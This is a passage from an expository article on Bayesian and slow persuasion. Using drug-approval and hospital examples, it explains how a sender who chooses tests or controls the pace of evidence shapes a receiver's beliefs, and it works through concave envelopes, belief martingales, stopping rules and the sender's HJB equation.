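# Persuasion when evidence takes time: how a sender who controls the rate of information steers a receiver's beliefs

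## What is persuasion by information, before time enters?

Bayesian persuasion is the part of game theory that studies how one party, the sender, can steer the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence the receiver will see. The receiver sees the evidence, revises his belief and acts. The sender can often gain a good deal this way, even though she cannot pay the receiver or lie to him, and he knows she picked the evidence to suit herself.

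In the standard model, the sender runs a single test, the result arrives at once, and the receiver decides. In some newer models, evidence arrives gradually, and the problem is how fast the sender should let it arrive. Most of the tools for analyzing these models come from the standard one.

### A drug maker and a regulator

Suppose a firm has a new drug that either works (the high state) or does not (the low state). Neither the firm nor the regulator knows which, and both start with a prior probability of 0.3 that it works. The regulator earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, so it approves the drug only if its belief that the drug works is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does what the sender, here the firm, prefers. The firm earns 1 from approval and 0 from rejection, whether or not the drug works. Kamenica and Gentzkow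 (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to get the verdict right.

The firm can choose only the test. A test, or signal, specifies how likely each result is if the drug works and how likely each is if it doesn't. The regulator rejects the drug if there is no test, but with a perfect test it approves whenever the drug works, which is 30 percent of the time.

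The firm can do better than that. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains how by moving cases between bins. Suppose there are ten drugs, three good and seven bad. A perfect test puts the good ones in a "pass" bin and the bad ones in a "fail" bin. If the firm moves one bad drug into the pass bin, three of the four drugs there are good, so the regulator's belief on seeing a pass is 0.75, and it still approves. The firm now gets four approvals in ten. Moving a second bad drug lowers the belief after a pass to 0.6, and moving a third lowers it to exactly 0.5, which is just enough for approval. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, about 0.43, and the regulator would reject everything in the bin.

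So the firm's best test passes every good drug and passes a bad one with probability 3/7. The regulator approves 60 percent of all the drugs tested, even though it knows that 70 percent of them are bad.

| Test | Beliefs it leads to | Chance of approval | Chance the regulator decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Perfect | 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Passes one bad drug in seven | 0 or 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
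| Passes three bad drugs in seven | 0 or 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The last column shows that under the firm's favourite test the regulator is right exactly as often as it would be with no test. It makes three mistakes in ten either way, but the test changes the mistakes from rejecting good drugs to approving bad ones. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) state more generally in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that when the sender persuades optimally in this two-action setting, the receiver gains nothing from listening. He also loses nothing, so in the static model he has no reason to refuse.

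### Which beliefs can a test produce?

The best test is easier to find if we think about beliefs rather than tests. Each result leads the regulator to a posterior, the belief it holds after seeing that result. A test therefore amounts to a lottery over posteriors.

Bayes's rule puts one restriction on the lottery, which is that the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, must average to the prior. The chance of a pass times the belief after a pass is the probability that the drug works and passes, and the same product for a fail is the probability that it works and fails. These add up to the probability that the drug works, which is 0.3 whatever the test. Economists call a lottery that meets this restriction Bayes plausible. The firm's best test meets it, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

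What makes the idea useful is that there is no other restriction. Take any set of posteriors and weights that average to the prior, and some test produces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the recipe. Let μ₀(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, let μₛ(ω) be the probability of that state in the belief that result s should lead to, and let τₛ be the chance you want that belief to have. Then, in state ω, the test should give result s with probability

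π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τₛ / μ₀(ω).

This is Bayes's rule rearranged to give the probability of each result in each state. For a pass, a good drug must pass with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and a bad one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, which is the same test we got from the bins. The formula always gives proper probabilities because, for each state, the probabilities of the results add up to the average posterior divided by the prior, and Bayes plausibility makes that ratio 1.

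So the firm can choose the lottery over beliefs it likes best. Suppose it aims for a high belief h, at which the regulator approves, and a low belief l, at which the regulator rejects. For the beliefs to average to the prior p, the high belief must occur with probability (p − l)/(h − l). This probability rises as h or l falls, so the firm should set l to 0 and h to the lowest belief that still wins approval.

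No test, however many possible results it has, can produce beliefs of 0.5 or more with a probability above 0.6. If one did, those beliefs alone would contribute more than 0.3 to the average, and because beliefs can't be negative, the others couldn't bring it back down to 0.3.

The same reasoning works for other thresholds. Che and colleagues show that the chance of approval is the prior divided by the threshold, which depends on what the receiver stands to lose. If approving a bad drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the regulator approves only when its belief that the drug is good reaches 0.75, and the firm's best chance drops to 0.4.

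### The concave envelope

The drug case is simple enough to solve with bins. For other payoffs Kamenica and Gentzkow use a picture.

The graph of u(p) shows the sender's payoff at each belief p the receiver might hold, assuming the receiver takes his best action at that belief. In the drug case, the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. If a straight line joins two points on the graph, its height above the prior is the sender's expected payoff from a test that leads to those two beliefs, because the same weights that average the beliefs to the prior also average the payoffs. The sender can achieve every expected payoff that such averaging produces, and no others.

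The best she can do at each prior is therefore the greatest height that any line between two points of the graph reaches at that prior. These heights form the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. For the regulator's step, the envelope is 2p up to 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so at a prior of 0.3 it is 0.6.

The picture also shows when the sender can gain from providing information. If the envelope lies above the graph at the prior, she splits the prior between the two beliefs where the envelope's straight piece meets the graph, here 0 and 0.5. If the two coincide at the prior, she cannot do better than staying silent. For example, a firm whose drug starts with a belief of 0.6 already has its approval, so it has nothing to gain from providing information.

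How much the sender should reveal depends on the shape of u. If u bends upward everywhere, like p², the envelope is the straight line from end to end and she reveals everything, while if u bends downward everywhere, like √p, the envelope is u itself and she reveals nothing. Many cases fall in between. In the drug example, the firm gains because the regulator is already rejecting at 0.3, so bad news doesn't hurt the firm, while good news, if strong enough, leads to approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that the sender gains from persuasion if the receiver prefers his current action to every other by some margin and there is any belief she would want to share with him if she held it.

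The envelope is older than the theory of persuasion. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s to study two players with opposed interests who play the same game repeatedly, when only one of them knows which of several games it is. Whenever the informed player acts on this knowledge, the moves reveal some of it. Sorin's review of their book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* traces the work to reports that a Princeton firm prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. Game theorists cited these reports for decades, though they were hard to obtain.

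The encyclopedia entry *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example in which only one player knows which of two equally likely games is being played. If the informed player uses this secret openly, the opponent soon works it out and holds the informed player's long-run payoff to zero. Ignoring the secret also yields zero. The best plan is to reveal the secret only partially. At the start, the informed player picks one of two moves at random, choosing the first with probability 3/4 in one game and 1/4 in the other, and then repeats that move forever. The opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there, and the informed player earns 1 per round, which is the height of the envelope at a belief of 1/2.

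Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the same mathematics applies to both problems. In an infinitely repeated game, the opening moves don't affect the long-run average payoff, so a player can use them purely as signals.

### What commitment means

The firm in this model chooses the test but cannot hide or alter the result. This is what commitment means here, and persuasion depends on it. If the firm saw the result privately and could report anything, it would report a pass even after a fail. The regulator would expect this and ignore the report, so its belief would stay at 0.3.

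Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical trials as an especially clear case where the assumption is realistic. Leading medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and drug makers must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a weaker assumption is enough. The firm may see the result first and decide whether to show it, provided that whatever it shows is verifiable and the regulator knows which test it ran. The regulator can then treat silence as a fail. The firm also wouldn't want to test further once the result is in, because after a fail the regulator's belief is 0 and no evidence will move it, and after a pass the firm already has what it wants.

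The model also assumes that the regulator knows which test the firm ran, which rules out a firm that quietly runs five trials and publishes one. The firm must also control all the evidence, since a study by an independent laboratory would change the result. Where commitment fails, the envelope is still an upper bound on the sender's payoff, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more.

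### Why nobody can make belief rise on average

Bayes plausibility means that the average posterior equals the prior, so a Bayesian never expects to become more or less convinced. This matters even more once evidence comes in stages. Liang explains the intuition: if you expected more information to change your mind in a particular direction, you should have changed it already. A Bayesian's belief is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected future value always equals its present value.

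People do break the rule. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* recalls Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft, who saw that accusers took flight as proof of guilt and took staying put as proof that the devil had detained her. If both possible observations would raise your belief, it should have been higher before you looked. (How far ordinary people's beliefs behave like martingales is a question for experiments.)

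Because of this property, no test can raise the regulator's average belief above 0.3. A series of tests can't either, since each one leaves the average unchanged. But the firm can choose how widely the belief spreads around 0.3. The variance of the posterior is 0 with no test, 0.06 with the firm's best test, and 0.21, the largest possible, with a perfect test.

The firm gains from spreading out the regulator's possible beliefs because the regulator's decision jumps at 0.5. Suppose instead that the regulator licensed the drug for a share of patients equal to its belief, and that the firm's profit were proportional to that share. Then u would be a straight line and every test would earn the firm 0.3 on average, so the firm would gain nothing from persuasion.

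This average is taken from the standpoint of someone who does not know the state. Under the firm's best test, a working drug always passes, so someone who knew that the drug works would expect the regulator's belief to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, while someone who knew that it doesn't would expect the belief to fall to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21. Weighting these expectations by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3 again.

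Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove in general that the probability a Bayesian gives to the true state, averaged over the evidence that state produces, is never lower than the prior. The increase can be tiny. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded slightly towards five. If it is loaded, one throw will most likely lower her belief, because four throws in five show another number, yet her expected belief is 0.10064. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) contains a stronger result about the whole distribution of the posterior, not just its average. The belief in the true state is at least as likely to exceed any given level when that state generates the evidence as it is under the prior. These results don't help the firm in the model, because it knows no more than the regulator does.

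### What the one-shot model leaves out

In the static model, the belief jumps straight from 0.3 to 0 or 0.5. Real evidence takes time to produce, and Escudé and Sinander (2023), in *Slow persuasion*, identify two consequences. An impatient sender values a later approval less than an immediate one, and the receiver may be acting throughout, on whatever belief he holds at the time. In their example, a firm's investors decide each month how much money to put in. Its managers cannot plan only for the belief they hope to reach, because they depend on the funding they receive at each belief along the way.

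When evidence takes time, the sender still cannot raise the receiver's belief on average, but she can also choose how fast it spreads out and when it stops spreading.

The receiver's position also changes. Che and colleagues consider a receiver who loses something with every moment of listening and can leave at any time. The test in the last row of the table, which is best for the firm, leaves the regulator exactly as well off as no test. So if waiting makes the regulator even slightly worse off, it will reject the drug on the first day.

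## How does the strength of a signal set the speed of belief?

Suppose the firm treats patients one after another and publishes each result immediately, instead of running one decisive test. Each patient gets a score, which averages 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. Scores vary widely between patients, with a standard deviation σ of 10. If the firm enrols λ patients a month, the running total of the scores, X, grows by an average of λ a month if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. Chance adds an error with variance σ²λ each month, because the variances of independent scores add up.

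Escudé and Sinander write the same process for evidence that flows without gaps:

dX = θλ dt + σ√λ dB.

θ is the state, 1 or 0, and dX is the change in the total over a short time dt. B is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Over any period of length t, B changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance t, independent of its past changes. The noise term contains √λ rather than λ because the coefficient on dB is a standard deviation. The graduality constraint caps λ, like a limit on how many patients the firm can enrol in a month.

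### From evidence to belief

Over a short time dt, the change dX follows a bell curve with variance σ²λ dt. The curve is centred on λ dt if the drug works and on 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other shows how many times likelier the observed change is if the drug works. The squares of dX cancel, which leaves the likelihood ratio

exp[(dX − λ dt/2)/σ²].

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by this ratio. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1−p)), because then the update is a sum:

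dℓ = (dX − λ dt/2)/σ².

So the log-odds rise when the total grows faster than λ/2, the midpoint between its two possible growth rates, and fall when it grows more slowly. A patient who scores 10.5 adds (10.5 − 0.5)/100 = 0.1 to the log-odds, regardless of how many patients came before.

The regulator, at belief p, expects the total to grow at the rate pλ. We can therefore write dX = pλ dt + σ√λ dB, where dB now stands for the part of the change that the regulator did not expect. Putting this into the equation for the log-odds gives

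dℓ = κ²(p − ½) dt + κ dB, with κ = √λ/σ.

The last step is to turn log-odds back into a belief. The belief is p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), a curve with slope p(1−p). If ℓ moved smoothly, dp would just be the slope times dℓ. But a Brownian motion moves by about √dt in a time dt, so the square of its movement is about dt, which is as large as the other terms in the equation. The curvature of p therefore matters, and Itô's formula, the chain rule for such processes, adds half the second derivative times κ² dt. The second derivative of p is p(1−p)(1−2p), so

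dp = p(1−p)[κ²(p − ½) dt + κ dB] + ½ p(1−p)(1−2p) κ² dt.

The two dt terms are equal and opposite, and what remains is

dp = κ p(1−p) dB = (√λ/σ) p(1−p) dB.

The equation has no dt term, so the belief has no predictable direction at any instant, which is the martingale property again. As Escudé and Sinander point out, B is a Brownian motion only for an observer who holds the belief p. For someone who knows the state, the belief drifts towards the truth, at the rate κ²p(1−p)² if the drug works and κ²p²(1−p) if it doesn't.

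The equation is older than the theory of slow persuasion. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) used it for a group of players who face the same uncertain option and learn from one another's trials. *The Optimal Level of Experimentation* (Moscarini and Smith, 2001) used it for a decision maker who chooses how much evidence to buy at each moment before acting. In that model, too, the belief in the high state rises only when the observations beat the decision maker's expectation, so good results that were expected leave it unchanged.

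### Why belief moves fastest in the middle

In a short time dt, the receiver's belief p typically moves by κp(1−p)√dt. The learning speed κ depends on the evidence, and p(1−p) depends on how sure the receiver already is.

Enrolling four times as many patients only doubles κ, because patients' errors partly cancel and the typical size of a belief's movement grows with the square root of their number. A better measure of how much evidence arrives per unit of time is κ² = λ/σ², which is proportional to λ. Moscarini and Smith likewise treat an experiment with twice as many observations as twice as informative. Halving σ, say with a better measure of recovery, would speed up learning as much as quadrupling the number of patients.

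The factor p(1−p) is largest at a belief of 1/2, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.21 at the regulator's prior of 0.3 and about 0.01 at a belief of 0.01. In the drug trial, a single patient typically moves the belief by 0.025 when it is 1/2 and by about 0.001 when it is 0.01.

Evidence of a given strength moves a belief less when the receiver is already nearly certain, because near 0 or 1 even doubling the odds barely changes the probability. Suppose a batch of results is twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so that it doubles the odds that the drug works. A regulator that starts at 1/2 goes from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, and its belief rises by 17 percentage points, to 0.67. A regulator that starts at 0.01 goes from 1:99 to 2:99, and its belief rises by about one point. At 0.99, the same batch adds about half a point. The log-odds shift by the same amount in all three cases.

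### The same path at a different speed

If we add up the changes in the log-odds since the start, we get

ℓ = ℓ₀ + (X − N/2)/σ²,

where N is the number of patients treated so far. The date does not appear. If the firm enrols 50 patients a month instead of 100, and they are the same patients in the same order, the regulator's belief after the 600th patient is exactly what it would have been, but it arrives in month 12 instead of month 6. Halving λ therefore runs the same belief path at half the speed.

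Escudé and Sinander build their evidence process in this way, measuring time by the sender's cumulative effort. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) write that the belief at date t under learning speed κ behaves like the belief at date κ²t under learning speed 1. The same holds if the sender keeps changing the rate, for instance by going faster at some beliefs than at others. As long as the evidence keeps accumulating without limit, the rate affects when the belief reaches a given value but not which values it can reach.

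If the sender instead sets λ to zero, the receiver's belief stays where it is until she raises the rate. The lack of new evidence doesn't make him suspicious, because everything she has produced is already public and she knows no more than he does. She can therefore hold the belief at any level it reaches, and which levels are worth holding depends on what the receiver does at each of them.

If the sender never freezes the belief, it eventually converges to the truth. When the drug works, the log-odds rise by κ²t/2 on average over a time t, while their standard deviation grows only as κ√t. Starting from even odds, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds are both 2 after a time of 4/κ², which is 400 patients in the example. At that point, there is still a 16 percent chance that the regulator thinks a working drug is more likely to be useless than not. This chance shrinks towards zero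 with more time, but the belief never reaches exactly 0 or 1 because the log-odds are finite at any finite time.

### How likely is the belief to reach a target, and how soon?

Suppose the firm stops the trial as soon as the regulator's belief reaches either a lower bound a or an upper bound b. Let h be the probability that it reaches b first. The final belief must still average to the starting value p, so the formula for a one-off test that leads to a or b applies here too:

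h = (p − a)/(b − a).

The speed of learning does not affect the probability that the belief reaches one threshold before another. A belief that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.5 before 0.1 with probability 0.2/0.4 = 1/2, whether the firm enrols ten patients a month or ten thousand.

The average time does depend on κ. To find it, consider the log-odds in favour of whichever state is true. If the drug works, ℓ rises at an average rate of κ²/2, and if it doesn't, −ℓ rises at the same rate. So the log-odds in favour of the truth always grow by κ²/2 per unit of time on average. An observer with belief p doesn't know which state is true, but can work out the expected value of these log-odds:

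Ψ(p) = p ln(p/(1−p)) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/p) = (2p−1) ln(p/(1−p)).

If the trial stops at a random time τ with a finite average, Ψ must have grown by κ²/2 times that average. Hence

E[τ] = (2/κ²)(E[Ψ(p_τ)] − Ψ(p₀)).

We can check this against the belief equation. By Itô's formula, Ψ(p) grows at an average rate of half its second derivative times κ²p²(1−p)², so the formula holds if Ψ″ = 1/(p²(1−p)²). Differentiating once gives

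Ψ′ = 2 ln(p/(1−p)) + (2p−1)/(p(1−p)),

and differentiating again gives

Ψ″ = 2/(p(1−p)) + [2p(1−p) + (2p−1)²]/(p²(1−p)²).

Since (2p−1)² = 1 − 4p(1−p), the bracket equals 1 − 2p(1−p). Over the common denominator p²(1−p)², the first fraction has numerator 2p(1−p), which cancels the −2p(1−p) in the bracket and leaves a total numerator of 1, as required.

For example, suppose the belief starts at 1/2 and the trial stops when it reaches 1/3 or 2/3. Ψ(1/2) is 0, and Ψ is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231, at both end points. The average time is therefore 0.46/κ², which is 46 patients in the drug trial. Starting from 1/2, the belief takes an average of 352 patients to reach 0.1 or 0.9, and 901 to reach 0.01 or 0.99.

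### The price of certainty

In the static model, the firm's best test moves the regulator's belief to either 0 or 0.5. The belief can't reach 0 in finite time, so the firm has to use a lower bound slightly above 0. The table shows what happens when the belief starts at 0.3 and the firm stops once the belief reaches 0.5 or the lower bound.

| Belief at which the firm gives up | Chance of approval | Average number of patients |
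|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 108 |
| 0.01 | 0.592 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 0.599 | 485 |
| 0 (never gives up) | 0.600 | infinite |

Lowering the bound from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 192 more patients on average and raises the chance of approval by nine percentage points. Lowering it further to 0.001 takes another 185 patients and raises the chance by less than one point.

In the last row, the firm continues until the belief reaches 0.5, however long that takes. If the drug works, the belief always reaches 0.5. The log-odds climb from −0.85 to 0 at an average rate of κ²/2, which takes 169 patients on average. If the drug doesn't work, the belief reaches 0.5 with probability 3/7, as in the static optimum. The other 4/7 of the bad drugs, which are 40 percent of all drugs, stay in trials forever while the belief sinks towards 0. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation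 of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, prove more generally that a stopping rule leads to a belief of exactly 0 or 1 with positive probability only if it has a positive probability of never stopping.

### Stopping rules can replace tests

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald studied a decision maker who pays for observations one at a time and must choose when to stop and decide. The decision maker cannot redesign the observations, so his choice seems much narrower than that of the sender in the static model, who can pick any test.

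Morris and Strack prove that, with two states, a sender who controls only when the evidence stops can produce every distribution of posteriors that a static sender can, provided she has enough time. Any distribution that averages to the prior can be produced by some rule for stopping a fixed Brownian stream of evidence, though if the distribution includes certainty, the rule must sometimes let the evidence run forever.

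If the sender targets two beliefs, the only rule that works is to stop when the belief first reaches either one. With more than two targets, many rules usually work. Suppose the belief starts at 1/2 and the sender wants it to end at 1/4 with probability 1/4, at 1/2 with probability 1/2 and at 3/4 with probability 1/4. She could toss a coin, stop immediately on heads, and on tails continue until the belief reaches 1/4 or 3/4. Without a coin, she could wait until the belief reaches 3/8 or 5/8, then continue from 3/8 until it reaches 1/4 or 1/2, or from 5/8 until it reaches 1/2 or 3/4.

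Both rules produce the same distribution of final beliefs, and both take 0.55/κ² on average because the expected time depends only on that distribution. If the cost per unit of time is constant, the sender's choice of distribution therefore determines the expected cost of persuasion. However, the coin changes how the stopping times are distributed, which matters if cost rises more than proportionally with the length of the wait.

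Morris and Strack extend the result to costs that vary with the current belief, and the total cost still depends only on the final distribution of beliefs. If the cost of sampling is proportional to p(1−p), so that it falls as the belief p nears certainty, the total cost is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Reaching certainty then has a finite cost, although it still takes infinitely long. They think such a cost may suit mental processing but seems less natural for physically collecting information, as in a drug trial. *The Cost of Information* (2018) supports the constant-cost version by deriving a cost of the same form from the axiom that independent experiments have constant marginal costs.

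With more than two states, the sender can produce some distributions of beliefs but not every one. Suppose the drug's average score could be 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. A static test could rule out 1 and leave 0 and 2 equally likely. No stopping rule can do this when the only evidence is the running total. After N patients, 0 and 2 are equally likely only if the total is N, which is the expected total for a drug with an average score of 1. So any evidence that keeps 0 and 2 equally likely also makes 1 more likely. With four or more states the sender is even more limited, because the posterior depends on only two numbers, the total and the time elapsed, while a belief over four states takes three numbers to describe.

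## How does a sender pace information when the receiver acts at every moment?

A hospital decides every month whether to keep using a drug, unlike a regulator, which approves it once. Suppose the firm selling the drug keeps running trials and publishes each result as it arrives. The hospital acts on its current belief about the drug, so the firm's earnings each month depend on what the hospital believes that month.

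Escudé and Sinander model this kind of situation. The state is fixed, and both players start with the same prior. At every instant, the receiver picks one of a finite number of actions, and the sender picks an intensity λ between 0 and a cap, λ̄. Each player gets a flow payoff, meaning a payoff per unit of time, which depends on the receiver's action and the state. Producing evidence doesn't reduce the sender's payoff directly, so the cap is the only limit on how much she produces. She discounts the future at a rate r, so a payoff at date t is worth e^(−rt) times the same payoff today. Their examples include firms courting investors and a funding body that commissions research to influence policy, where a scientific consensus may take dozens of studies to form.

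In the paper's main example, the hospital chooses between a risky action, using the drug, and a safe one, not using it. Using the drug costs the firm 1 a month and the hospital 2, whether or not it works. If it works, using it also brings each of them 3 a month. If the hospital doesn't use it, both get 0. When the hospital and the firm believe the drug works with probability p, using it is therefore worth 3p − 1 a month to the firm and 3p − 2 to the hospital. The hospital is willing to use the drug when p is at least 2/3, but the firm would like it to start at 1/3, so they disagree when p is between the two.

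### Why the receiver looks only at the present

In principle, the hospital could use its decisions as leverage, for instance by refusing the drug at a belief of 0.7 until the firm published more data. Escudé and Sinander exclude this kind of bargaining by studying Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's behaviour depends on the past only through the current belief. Each player's plan must also be a best response to the other's at every belief. Escudé and Sinander note that other equilibria may exist and may look quite different.

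In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the receiver acts myopically, taking whichever action gives him the highest payoff at his current belief. The flow of evidence depends on λ, which depends only on the belief, so nothing he does today changes what he will learn tomorrow. He therefore has no reason to give up any payoff today, however much he discounts the future. The sender's problem is the same as if a new receiver arrived at every moment. Conversely, any myopic behaviour is part of some equilibrium, as long as the receiver breaks ties in a reasonably orderly way.

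*Continuous-time persuasion by filtering* (2024) points out that economists working on persuasion in continuous time have assumed a myopic receiver, because this lets them write down the kind of equation derived below. Escudé and Sinander instead derive myopia from their model, though their result depends on the restriction to Markov behaviour.

The sender commits only from moment to moment. Whatever evidence she produces becomes public, but she cannot bind herself to what she will produce later. She wouldn't gain from being able to, because a promise of future evidence cannot change what a myopic receiver does now. So she will still be willing to follow the plan she would have committed to at the start.

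This argument would fail if the sender could make future evidence depend on the receiver's past actions. Suppose the firm could credibly threaten to end its trials if the hospital ever stopped using the drug. A patient hospital that valued the evidence might then keep using the drug at beliefs somewhat below 2/3. Markov equilibrium rules out such threats. Escudé and Sinander point out that commitment also has value in models where the receiver chooses when to take a single final action.

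### What a moment of evidence is worth

The receiver's action depends only on his belief p, so the sender's flow payoff is a function u(p), as in the static model. For the firm, u(p) is 0 when p is below 2/3 and 3p − 1 otherwise, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 2/3.

Let v(p) be the sender's value, the most she can expect to earn from belief p onwards:

v(p₀) = max E[r ∫ e^(−rt) u(p_t) dt],

where the integral runs from today to infinity. The factor r turns the discounted total into a weighted average of flow payoffs. A payoff of 1 forever then has a value of 1, and we can compare v directly with u.

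To find v, suppose the sender uses intensity λ for a short time dt and behaves optimally afterwards. She earns r u(p) dt now, and she then has the value of the new belief, discounted by 1 − r dt:

v(p) = r u(p) dt + (1 − r dt) E[v(p + dp)].

From the belief equation, dp is zero on average and its square is (λ/σ²) p²(1−p)² dt on average. Expanding v to second order gives

E[v(p + dp)] = v(p) + ½ v″(p) (λ/σ²) p²(1−p)² dt.

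The slope of v has dropped out because the belief has no predictable direction. If we substitute this into the first equation, ignore terms in dt², cancel v(p) and divide by r dt, we get

v(p) = u(p) + (λ/(2rσ²)) p²(1−p)² v″(p).

The sender chooses λ to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Writing κ = √λ̄/σ for the learning speed at full intensity, we arrive at

v(p) = u(p) + (κ²/2r) p²(1−p)² max{0, v″(p)}.

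This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation of the sender's problem. The sender's value equals her present payoff plus the discounted value of the information that arrives now. The second term depends on how fast the belief moves and on the curvature of v. Where v curves upward, the sender gains more from a small rise in the belief than she loses from an equal fall, so she benefits from letting the belief move even though it is no more likely to rise than to fall.

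### All or nothing

In the equation before the last, λ multiplies v″, so each extra unit of intensity changes the sender's value by the same amount. She therefore goes to the cap if v″ is positive and produces no information if v″ is negative. An intermediate intensity is never better than both extremes.

Intensity changes only how fast the belief moves along its path. An impatient sender therefore wants to move the belief as fast as she can if the path is worth following, and otherwise should leave the belief where it is.

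The HJB equation also shows where each choice applies, because the second term is positive exactly where v exceeds u. Escudé and Sinander prove that it is optimal for the sender to provide evidence at full intensity at every belief where v(p) is greater than u(p), and to provide none where the two are equal. The belief therefore moves at top speed until it reaches a level where v equals u, where the sender stops providing evidence and the belief stays for good.

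Sometimes other policies are also optimal. On a stretch where v equals u and u is a straight line, a little evidence doesn't change the sender's payoff on average, so she is indifferent between producing it and not.

### Why the value function can have kinks

The derivation required v to have a second derivative everywhere, but it may not have one. If evidence arrives so slowly that the firm prefers to stop as soon as the belief reaches 2/3, then above 2/3, v is 3p − 1, with a slope of 3. Below 2/3, v is the discounted value of waiting for the belief to reach 2/3, and it rises steeply towards 1 as the wait shortens. The two pieces meet in a corner at 2/3, so v″ does not exist there.

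The corner arises because the sender can freeze the belief and because her payoff jumps when the receiver switches actions. Strulovici and Szydlowski (2012), in *On the Smoothness of Value Functions and the Existence of Optimal Strategies*, prove that value functions for a broad class of such problems are twice continuously differentiable. Slow persuasion violates two of their conditions: the state variable, here the belief, must keep fluctuating whatever the decision maker does, and the flow payoff must change at most in proportion to the change in that variable.

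Even so, a corner in v can only point upwards, like the ridge of a roof. Suppose one pointed downwards. If the sender let evidence flow for a short time dt, the belief would move by about √dt to one side or the other, and the average of v on the two sides would exceed its value at the corner by an amount proportional to √dt. Any loss in the meantime would be proportional to dt, which is much smaller than √dt when dt is small. She could therefore earn more than v, which is impossible because v is by definition the most she can earn. At a corner that points upwards, letting evidence flow would instead lose her an amount proportional to √dt, so she freezes the belief there and v equals u.

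### Solving an equation at a corner

Mathematicians handle corners with viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in 1983. Calder's lecture slides, *Math 8590*, list optimal control among the fields where important equations have no smooth solution. Their first example is the distance to a given set of points. In a corridor with a door at each end, the distance to the nearest door rises with slope 1 from one end and falls with slope −1 towards the other, with a corner in the middle. It satisfies the equation "the slope is 1 or −1" everywhere except at that corner. Any zigzag with those slopes also satisfies it except at its corners, so we need a rule to pick out the right function.

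The rule is to test v with smooth functions that touch it. Even where v has no second derivative, a smooth function φ that touches v does have one. Call v a viscosity solution of the HJB equation if it meets two conditions at every belief p strictly between 0 and 1:

- If φ touches v at p from above, then v(p) ≤ u(p) + (κ²/2r) p²(1−p)² max{0, φ″(p)}.
- If φ touches v at p from below, then v(p) ≥ u(p) + (κ²/2r) p²(1−p)² max{0, φ″(p)}.

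Where u jumps, the first condition uses the higher of the values around the jump and the second uses the lower.

Where v is smooth, φ can be v itself, and the two conditions together reduce to the ordinary equation. At the firm's corner, 2/3, a straight line can touch v from above. A straight line has φ″ = 0, so the first condition gives v(2/3) ≤ 1. No smooth function can touch an upward corner from below, so the second condition places no restriction on v there. The firm can earn 1 by holding the belief at 2/3, so v(2/3) is exactly 1.

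At a V-shaped corner, by contrast, smooth functions with arbitrarily large φ″ fit underneath. The second condition would then require v to exceed every bound, which is impossible because the sender's payoffs are bounded. Escudé and Sinander use this argument to rule out such corners.

Escudé and Sinander's main technical result is that the sender's value function is a viscosity solution of the HJB equation, with v = u at beliefs 0 and 1. They need u to be only piecewise continuous, which allows isolated jumps. The textbook version of the theorem assumes that u is continuous, which is unsuitable for a game because the sender's payoff can jump whenever the receiver changes his action.

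The usual proof compares v with the payoff from running at full intensity for a very short time. It relies on u hardly changing during that time, so it fails when the belief starts exactly at a jump in u. Escudé and Sinander show that near a jump the average payoff over a very short time cannot fall below the lower of the values around the jump, which is all the second condition requires. They expect the theorem to be useful for other continuous-time games in which one player's payoff depends on when another player switches actions.

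### Between the present payoff and the concave envelope

Escudé and Sinander derive from this theorem that v is continuous and lies between u and the concave envelope of u. The sender can always earn u(p) by producing no evidence. She cannot earn more than the envelope because the expected belief at every future date equals today's belief, so her expected payoff on any date cannot exceed what the best static test would give her. All three functions are equal at beliefs 0 and 1, where evidence has no effect.

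At any belief in between, either v equals u and the sender can stop, or v is strictly convex, satisfies the HJB equation away from any jump in u, and lies strictly below the envelope.

The envelope is a straight line wherever it lies above u. When evidence arrives slowly, v falls below that line because of the delay and the receiver's actions in the meantime.

These properties are enough to calculate v. We solve the differential equation on each interval where the sender provides information, then choose the constants so that the pieces meet at the same height. If the sender keeps providing information at a belief where u jumps, the pieces must also meet with the same slope there, a condition that economists call smooth pasting.

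### When does the firm continue past 2/3?

Below 2/3 the firm earns nothing, so u = 0. It has nothing to lose there and runs its trials at full intensity. The HJB equation becomes

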